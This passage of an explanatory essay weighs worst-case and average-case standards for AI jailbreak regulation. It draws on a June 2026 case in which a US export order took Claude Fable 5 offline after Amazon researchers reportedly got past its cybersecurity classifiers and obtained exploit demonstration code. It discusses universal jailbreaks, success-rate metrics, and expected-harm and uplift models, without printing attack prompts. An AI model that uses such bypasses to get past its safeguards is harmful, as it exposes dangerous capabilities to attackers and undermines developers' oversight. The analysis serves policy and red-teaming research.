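# Should one exploitable gap block an AI model? Worst-case and average-case standards in AI safety regulation

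## What it means to judge a model by its average or its worst case

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can write software, explain chemistry and work through long technical tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or work towards building a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards to their most capable models, but testers keep finding ways around those safeguards.

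No one knows how to make a model impossible to trick, so a regulator who wants to limit misuse has to decide how much to tolerate. An average-case standard judges a model by how often attempts at misuse succeed across ordinary users and requests. A worst-case standard judges it by the most damaging bypass of its safeguards that a capable attacker could find. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. The choice became urgent in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported bypass led Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

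### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop harmful use of a model. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Account checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name, and monitoring lets the developer search past conversations for patterns of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all of these, pays outsiders to report bypasses, and retrains its model and classifiers on the new cases every 24 hours. Each safeguard fails some of the time, so developers combine several in the hope that they will rarely all fail at once. Engineers call this approach defence in depth.

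Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look almost innocent, but it also blocks programmers with ordinary questions.

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak can be reused to unlock a wide range of harmful ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key".

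A jailbreak's danger depends on more than its breadth, though. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin or a little beyond it, from narrow harmful ones, which extract something the company meant to block. A rule that simply counted bypasses would treat the two alike. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic also allows that a narrow technique can be severe if its one output is a new critical flaw in widely used software.

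Testers also disagree about how broad "universal" has to be. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applies the word when the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses it for techniques that work across a range of harmful request categories. Davies, a UK AISI researcher, instead describes in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* a technique that keeps working throughout a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, rather than just producing a single bad answer.

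Other groups set numerical thresholds. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers gave red-teamers, people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, eight harmful questions and asked for a strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from the same model without safeguards. An attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions is a "high-risk vulnerability". In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Clymer and colleagues are stricter about the quality of answers. They define a universal jailbreak as a method that converts any question into one that gets the response unrestricted access would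 have given.

A technique that works on 80% of hacking requests and on nothing else is universal by FAR.AI's threshold. It may not be universal by UK AISI's wording, and it fails the test in the safety case if it produces vaguer answers than the unguarded model gives. So a developer can announce that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, a tester can announce one, and both can be right about the same model. A law that relied on the term would have to set its own threshold.

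### Average success, worst bypass and expected harm

Much of the argument about standards runs together three quantities that can point in opposite directions.

Researchers most often report the **average success rate**, which they call the "attack success rate". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of rule-breaking responses under attack by the number of responses evaluated. If 30 of 1,000 responses break the rules, the rate is 3%. The benchmark also gives the rate for the same requests without an attack, because some models answer a few of them anyway and testers should not attribute those answers to the attack.

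An attack's success rate depends on how successes are counted. Suppose a tester tries ten harmful goals, ten times each, and each goal gets through once. Averaged over attempts, the success rate is 10%. If a goal counts as broken once any attempt on it succeeds, the rate is 100%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both methods, plus one that counts a goal as broken if any of several variants of the attack works, and warns that mixing them makes comparisons unfair. The number of attempts also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 independent attempts.

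An average also doesn't show how success is spread across attacks. If 99 of 100 attack variants never work and one always does, the average success rate is 1%. The average is the same if every variant works one time in a hundred, but in the first case an attacker who can find the one that always works has a dependable way in. This is why *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls a single rate incomplete without data on how the variants performed.

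"The worst bypass" can mean the worst that exists or the worst that anyone has found, and people confuse the two without noticing. Nobody can measure the worst that exists. Red-teaming finds some bypasses, and how bad they are depends on who searched, for how long and with what methods. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in two of the four models they tested. They estimated a minimum cost for finding one by their method, but did not declare those models secure. They noted that they had left out attacks that adapt step by step to a model's responses, which they describe as powerful.

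A regulator with a worst-case standard therefore has to use a stand-in for the true worst case, such as "the worst bypass that this team found in this many hours". Whoever chooses the team and the hours decides much of what the rule requires.

**Expected harm** starts from the attackers. Sort them into types, multiply three numbers for each type, and add up the results:

> Expected harm = the sum, over all types of attacker, of (number of attackers × chance of getting through × harm per success)

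"Chance of getting through" here means the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards at some point, however many tries that takes. "Harm per success" is the average harm across everyone who gets through, including those who then fail for some other reason, such as lacking the equipment, nerve or luck to use a working answer from the model.

Risk analysts break risk down in different ways. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. They object to AI companies' safety frameworks setting thresholds for what a model can do, since capability is only a source of risk. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. In their version, safeguards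 work by slowing attackers down. An attacker who must spend extra days getting around them needs more total effort for the same chance of success, and some people will give up first.

### Two invented models

Suppose 100,000 casual misusers each do 1 unit of harm if they get through, and 10 expert teams each do 1,000 units. Two models have different weaknesses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
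| Casual misusers who get through | 2%, or 2,000 people | 0.01%, or 10 people |
| Harm from casual misusers | 2,000 | 10 |
| Expert teams that get through, on average | 1%, or 0.1 teams | 30%, or 3 teams |
| Harm from expert teams | 100 | 3,000 |
| **Total expected harm** | **2,100** | **3,010** |

Model B does over 40% more harm than Model A, even though casual misusers succeed against it only 1/200th as often. The three teams that succeed against Model B cause more harm than all the casual misusers who succeed against Model A. A regulator who looked only at the average would therefore approve the more harmful model.

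If a successful team causes 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, Model A's total is 2,010 and Model B's is 310. The order reverses, even though the models and their safeguards are the same. A regulator who looked only at the worst bypass would reject Model B, which does less than a sixth as much harm as Model A. The two totals are equal when each successful team causes about 686 units of harm.

The result is just as sensitive to the number of expert teams. At the earlier figure of 1,000 units per success, Model B does more harm than Model A if there are seven expert teams in the world, but less if there are six.

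Nobody can count attackers that precisely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers into five levels, from lone amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 to the priority cyber units of leading states. The middle level is criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. For a scenario in which these mid-level groups hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom, the paper's best estimate is 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. In the invented example, uncertainty about this one input is enough to change which model does more harm. With one team, Model B does 310 units of harm and Model A does 2,010. With forty teams, Model B does 12,010 and Model A does 2,400.

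Murray and colleagues' nine cybersecurity experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many attackers AI would add and how much damage each attack would do, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but it is still a problem for the example, which depends on those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They also assume that attackers already have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, so they estimate attackers and damage but not the effect of safeguards. Jailbreak tests roughly do the reverse, measuring safeguards but not the number of attackers or the damage they would do.

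Judging which model is safer requires facts about attackers and harm, as well as the average success rate or the worst bypass. People who defend a worst-case standard are assuming that a few capable attackers cause most of the damage, while those who defend an average-case standard are assuming that the many ordinary attackers do. Either assumption may be right, and the answer probably differs by field. Ordinary attackers plausibly matter more in petty online crime, but a single successful attack with a biological weapon could cause more harm than all other misuse combined.

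Minimizing expected harm is also a disputable goal. A certain loss of 3,000 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing three million have the same expected value, but a government might reasonably fear the gamble more. That would be a reason to give rare disasters extra weight, though the government would still need to know how likely they are.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Some people who get past a model's safeguards could have done the same damage without the model. Uplift is the part of expected harm that people could not have caused with other available tools. Clymer and colleagues define it as the risk with the safeguarded model deployed minus the risk if the developer had never deployed it.

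In the example, suppose an expert team could already do 800 of its 1,000 units of harm with tools it owns, while casual misusers have no alternative. Each successful team then adds only 200 units. Model A's uplift is 2,020 units and Model B's is 610, so the ranking reverses again, this time without any change to the original damage figures. Experts tend to have more alternatives than amateurs, which weakens the case for worrying about them most, unless a model can do things that no expert's existing tools can.

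The size of the uplift also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real and serious software flaw that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have helped an attacker a great deal, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would give no uplift, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

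The estimate of how much risk a model adds also depends on the baseline. The safety case compares the world with one without this assistant. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology, compare it with one where attackers make little or no use of AI. The difference between these baselines matters more as the number of models grows. If five rival models can all do the same dangerous thing, each developer can truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk, while the five together may have added a lot. A regulator deciding about one model will want the first comparison, but a regulator worried about the whole market also needs the second.

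### Blocking, withdrawing and fixing

People often argue about whether a gap is "acceptable" without saying which decision depends on the answer. A regulator can face at least three such decisions: whether to refuse a release, whether to order a developer to withdraw a model already in use, and whether to order a fix while the model stays available.

Before release, almost all the evidence about a model comes from tests. Nobody depends on the model yet, so blocking it means a delay and the loss of whatever good it would have done in the meantime. After release, many more people probe the safeguards and find more bypasses. There may also be evidence of real misuse, or an informative lack of it. But withdrawing the model takes a working tool away from everyone, including the security teams who use it for defence. A gap that justifies delaying a launch by two weeks for repairs therefore does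 not necessarily justify withdrawing a product that people rely on for their work.

Ordering a fix is usually the mildest response, but fixes have drawbacks. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it also made the model refuse more harmless coding requests. A repair may block one technique and leave similar ones working. Options between a patch and a shutdown include broader corrections to the safeguards and limiting access to users with a verified identity, both of which CNAS lists.

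One risk threshold can govern all of these decisions. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer does not deploy a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and it keeps red-teaming after deployment. If the estimate climbs towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Whether a month is soon enough depends on how fast an attacker can use the model's answers to cause harm. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the attackers needed time to carry out their plans, so the developer had time for a repair. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harm that someone could do within days. The calculation also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it doesn't show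 how long a regulator would have if an expert team found the gap first.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model does not, because anyone can download and change its parameters. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch the released copies. A withdrawal order cannot remove copies people have already downloaded, either. For these models, the decision to allow a release is the only one of the three that has much effect, so a regulator has reason to demand more evidence before making it.

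## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after it became available. The dates are well established, but much of the rest of the account comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon. These sources disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

### One model in two versions

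In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations so they could repair their own software before hackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports 12 launch partners and about 40 more companies that joined later.

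On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, described in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, as "two configurations" of one new model (Anthropic, 2026). The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The version released to everyone, Claude Fable 5, came with safety classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

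The government was worried because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought too risky to offer to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if those safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the danger would be large enough to prompt government intervention in other industries. But the danger depends on how much a particular bypass exposes. A narrow one gives access to only a small part of what Mythos 5 can do, and many other models may be able to do the same things.

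When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outside bug hunters had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

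It is unclear whether the government had agreed to a release on these terms. Anthropic says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. Either way, the release did not require a licence. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, but compliance was voluntary.

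### From Amazon's researchers to the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 the week it launched and found a way past some of its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

The government heard about the finding on Thursday 11 June from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised it almost by accident, on a pre-scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was instead answering a request from the administration for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its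 advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private, which is consistent with either account.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials to complain on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, so the warning that prompted the order was not only about Fable 5.

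A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials then had the National Security Agency (NSA) look at Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof". The claim that this review took place rests on that official's word, and the account doesn't specify what was proved. An agency can confirm that a bypass works without showing that it gives an attacker anything new, and Anthropic was disputing only the second point.

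Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and later added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. On 15 June Axios reported, citing the White House, that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off that company's access without any such threat.

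*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials imposed the controls partly because they also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Even without this thinly sourced claim, the telecoms dispute makes the case an imperfect test of how the government treats a single gap. Amazon's report reached people who already distrusted Anthropic and were already considering controls. If another developer's model had the same bypass, officials might have only phoned the developer and set a deadline for a patch.

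By Friday morning Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were meeting about it. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Cai and Haslett report that he defended the safeguards and argued that a specific bypass did not pose the same risk as one that removed all of them. He did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross.

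### The export-control letter

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rulemaking. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or give any foreign national access, and violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

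Foreign nationals inside the United States were covered because of the "deemed export" rule in American export law, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents. It still applied to Anthropic staff who were neither, so the company could not let some of its researchers use the model they were supposed to repair.

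The directive's terms would have let Americans keep using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying. The company later said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical explanation is credible by itself. Many people reached the models through other companies' software, and a law firm's note to clients, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that those companies might also have to screen their own foreign employees and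 contractors.

The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

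Lawyers doubted that either provision reached this far. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Nor had it treated the use of software over the internet as an export, and it had concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such use is not one. A bill to give it that power was still before Congress. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that user. The department might reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model by training on its answers. That reply would probably fail, the essay argues, because the regulations do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could,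 with much work, reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, arguing that some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if the safeguards were also too weak to prevent such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later.

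Both provisions concern who might receive a technology, and neither sets out how strong a model's safeguards have to be. Under them, a jailbreak matters only because it might make an unacceptable risk more likely. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern, so we can only infer the government's standard from what officials told Anthropic and the press.

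### Two accounts of the finding

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the administration's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. He had left that job earlier in the year to join the President's council of science and technology advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He posted his version on X the weekend after the shutdown, and Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises it. Most of the other officials spoke anonymously.

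| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened | The "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes Sacks | A few minor software flaws that people already knew about |
| Whether other models matter | No other model had passed the bar Mythos set, an official told Axios | Other public models find the same flaws, with no bypass needed |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Sacks in Nolan | The company did not refuse to resolve it, a source close to it told Axios |
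| The evidence | The NSA's check gave officials "proof", one told Cai and Haslett | The government offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass |

The conflicting accounts of Anthropic's response may describe the same phone calls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". Amodei did argue on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic did not take the model down within 90 minutes. It would be fair for officials to call that a refusal and for Anthropic to say it was still discussing what needed fixing.

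The disagreement about other models is more important. Officials compared whole models and reasoned that because Mythos could do things no other model could, a hole in its safeguards was more dangerous than a hole in any other model's. Anthropic compared outputs and held that what the Amazon researchers had extracted was nothing special. Both claims can be true, and which comparison should decide the matter depends on whether the same technique could have extracted something worse.

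Anthropic's main evidence is a test it ran while the models were offline and described on 30 June. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic named eight models that could also produce the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.4.

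If the result is right, the researchers' findings gave an attacker almost no uplift, because anyone could have got them elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it names the models in its post without giving the number of attempts or the success rates. Repeating Amazon's examples also cannot show how the technique would perform on harder ones. Mythos 5 may be the only model that finds difficult, unknown flaws, even if models of all sizes find easy ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and opened only one borderline behaviour, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. Tests on harder targets would be better evidence about whether the technique exposes such abilities than the replication is.

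Anthropic's account of the finding also changed between its two statements. On 12 June, it described a demonstration that identified a few known flaws, and it did not mention any exploit code. Its 30 June post, which followed more than two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, also reported an exploit demonstration. This makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested, even if every other model could do the same.

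Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, provides the best check on both sides' claims. Anthropic privately showed her the research paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and she concluded that the order was "misguided". In her view, Fable 5 had given the researchers ordinary defensive help that security teams need from an AI model, which she did not consider a bypass. She argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. According to Kahn (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

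Moussouris's account helps correct some of the press coverage. Mayer Brown, summarising public reports, describes a bypass that gave access to abilities such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Neither kind of test shows Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in software that people use, though it might have been able to do so with the same technique.

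Moussouris is well qualified to judge the paper, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, and the paper was not public, so other experts could not check her reading. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to a news report reproduced in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Moussouris, who also signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of how much defenders wanted the model back.

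### What would have been enough

During the talks, officials and people close to them gave reporters different ideas of what would bring Fable 5 back. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and thought this would be easy. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Another source suggested to Axios that the model's return might depend on Anthropic changing its attitude so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

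WIRED reported the strictest demand, which was that Anthropic make Fable 5's guardrails impossible to circumvent. Herrera and Nolan also relay press accounts of officials insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. This is a pure worst-case standard, under which one working bypass of any kind would be enough to keep a model off the market. No official seems to have made the demand publicly under their own name, so it may have been an opening position, one faction's wish, or a reporter's simplification of a more limited demand.

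Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday, with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and to write joint rules for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on it for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie quotes him as determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Since Mythos 5 lacks cybersecurity safeguards, he presumably meant the vetting of its users. Lutnick also wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.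 His letter left Fable 5, which has more safeguards, under the controls.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*).

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but this figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that the few attempts that still succeed produce answers that are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

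Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so a user whose request is blocked may well get a similar answer from Opus 4.8. The new classifier adds protection only if the technique could have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 cannot. Officials feared that it could, and Anthropic denied it.

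The new classifier blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Within days some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses that "Andrew", presumably its publisher's founder Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. In June Moussouris predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and Anthropic's description of the side effects partly supports her prediction. In July she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

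Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had got past, which is hard to reconcile with the order. But the public has only Anthropic's account of this opinion. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that administration officials had told CAISI, days after the executive order, to stop publishing its evaluations.

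The rest of the settlement concerned future models. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry. In addition, it set up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting jailbreaks, opened a programme for researchers to submit them, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

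The guardrails could still be circumvented. In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic repeated that probably no developer can make a model fully robust to jailbreaks, and wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks in its own model.

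## The case for blocking a model that has one serious gap

Nobody in the June dispute publicly gave a full theory of why one gap should keep a model off the market. David Sacks, the government's most visible defender, does not seem to hold one. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had made sure that the executive order on testing new models was voluntary and created no licensing system, which he thought the biggest laboratories would capture. He also wanted Fable 5 back online as soon as Anthropic patched the bypass.

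The case for blocking such a model has to be pieced together from three sources. US officials argued that only safeguards kept a dangerous capability from the public. Security engineers have long argued that attackers look for the weakest point, and writers on precaution have a theory of how to choose when nobody knows the odds. The position is most plausible for a serious gap, meaning one that gives access to a very harmful capability or might soon do so.

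### Attackers choose where to attack

An average success rate measures how often an attacker would succeed by picking a method at random. Real attackers use whatever they have heard works, so a well-informed attacker succeeds as often as the best method does. A tester can also lower the average without making the model any safer. If one of 100 methods always works and the rest never do, adding 900 useless methods to the test lowers the average from 1% to 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the working method still succeeds every time.

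Bruce Schneier's *The security mindset* (2008) describes security engineers' habit of asking how a system could fail as well as how it works. The website QuoteProject credits him with the advice never to underestimate the money, time and effort an adversary will spend, because "it's always better to assume the worst". Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that in June the US government feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services would get the models. An intelligence service can keep a team searching for months and may find a bypass that no public benchmark includes.

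But finding the weak point takes work, and most people who would misuse a model never find it, so the average is still informative about casual misuse. Someone who probes for weeks also leaves a trail of failed requests that can get their accounts banned. Intelligence services have other tools, so a bypass may add little to what they can already do. The argument shows that a good average cannot prove a model safe against well-resourced attackers, but it does not show how much harm they would do with the model.

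### One bypass can serve thousands of people

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and each has a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. If they all search separately and their chances are independent, about ten get through, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. Now suppose they all rely on someone posting a universal jailbreak online, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected number who get through is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

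The two situations are equally bad if harm rises in proportion to the number of successful attackers, but harm may rise faster than that. The specialists who help hospitals recover from hacking could perhaps handle ten attacks in a week, but not a thousand. A regulator who looks only at the expected number of successes would miss this extra harm.

A burglar who learns to open a type of lock still has to travel to each house. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), pointed out that software attacks have no such limit. Malicious code on a timer can go off all over the world at once, so he thought some costly protections against it might be worthwhile.

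Copying also helps the defender, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once. The developer will probably hear about a jailbreak that thousands of people are sharing. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to study and counter jailbreaks. A bypass that one group keeps secret may last longer, but thousands of strangers won't be using it. For the worst case to happen, a bypass must spread faster than the developer can respond, or one group must use a secret bypass on a huge scale without being noticed. Open-weight models are much more exposed, since nobody can patch the copies that people have downloaded.

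### When safeguards are the only barrier

James Wilson, an editor at the cybersecurity publication Risky Business, points out that Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so Anthropic's release strategy relies on those safeguards working (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*).

Sacks accused Anthropic of inconsistency. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious.

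He is right if the bypass unlocks what Anthropic held back. A developer that thinks an unguarded model is too dangerous to release cannot consistently offer a version that anyone can turn into the unguarded one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the advanced model's full cyber abilities.

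The public evidence doesn't support that report. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, those concerns centred on getting Fable 5 to write code that demonstrates a flaw. Security teams often use such code to understand and repair flaws. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. So the argument for blocking a model is sound for a universal jailbreak of one as capable as Mythos 5, but the events of June are a poor example of it.

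The argument may also apply to any particular model for only a short time. Uren thinks it somewhat likely that in a year or two people will be running open-weight models with abilities similar to Fable 5's on their own computers. If that happens, Fable 5's safeguards will no longer keep those abilities from the public, and the argument will apply only to newer and stronger models.

### A narrow gap may widen

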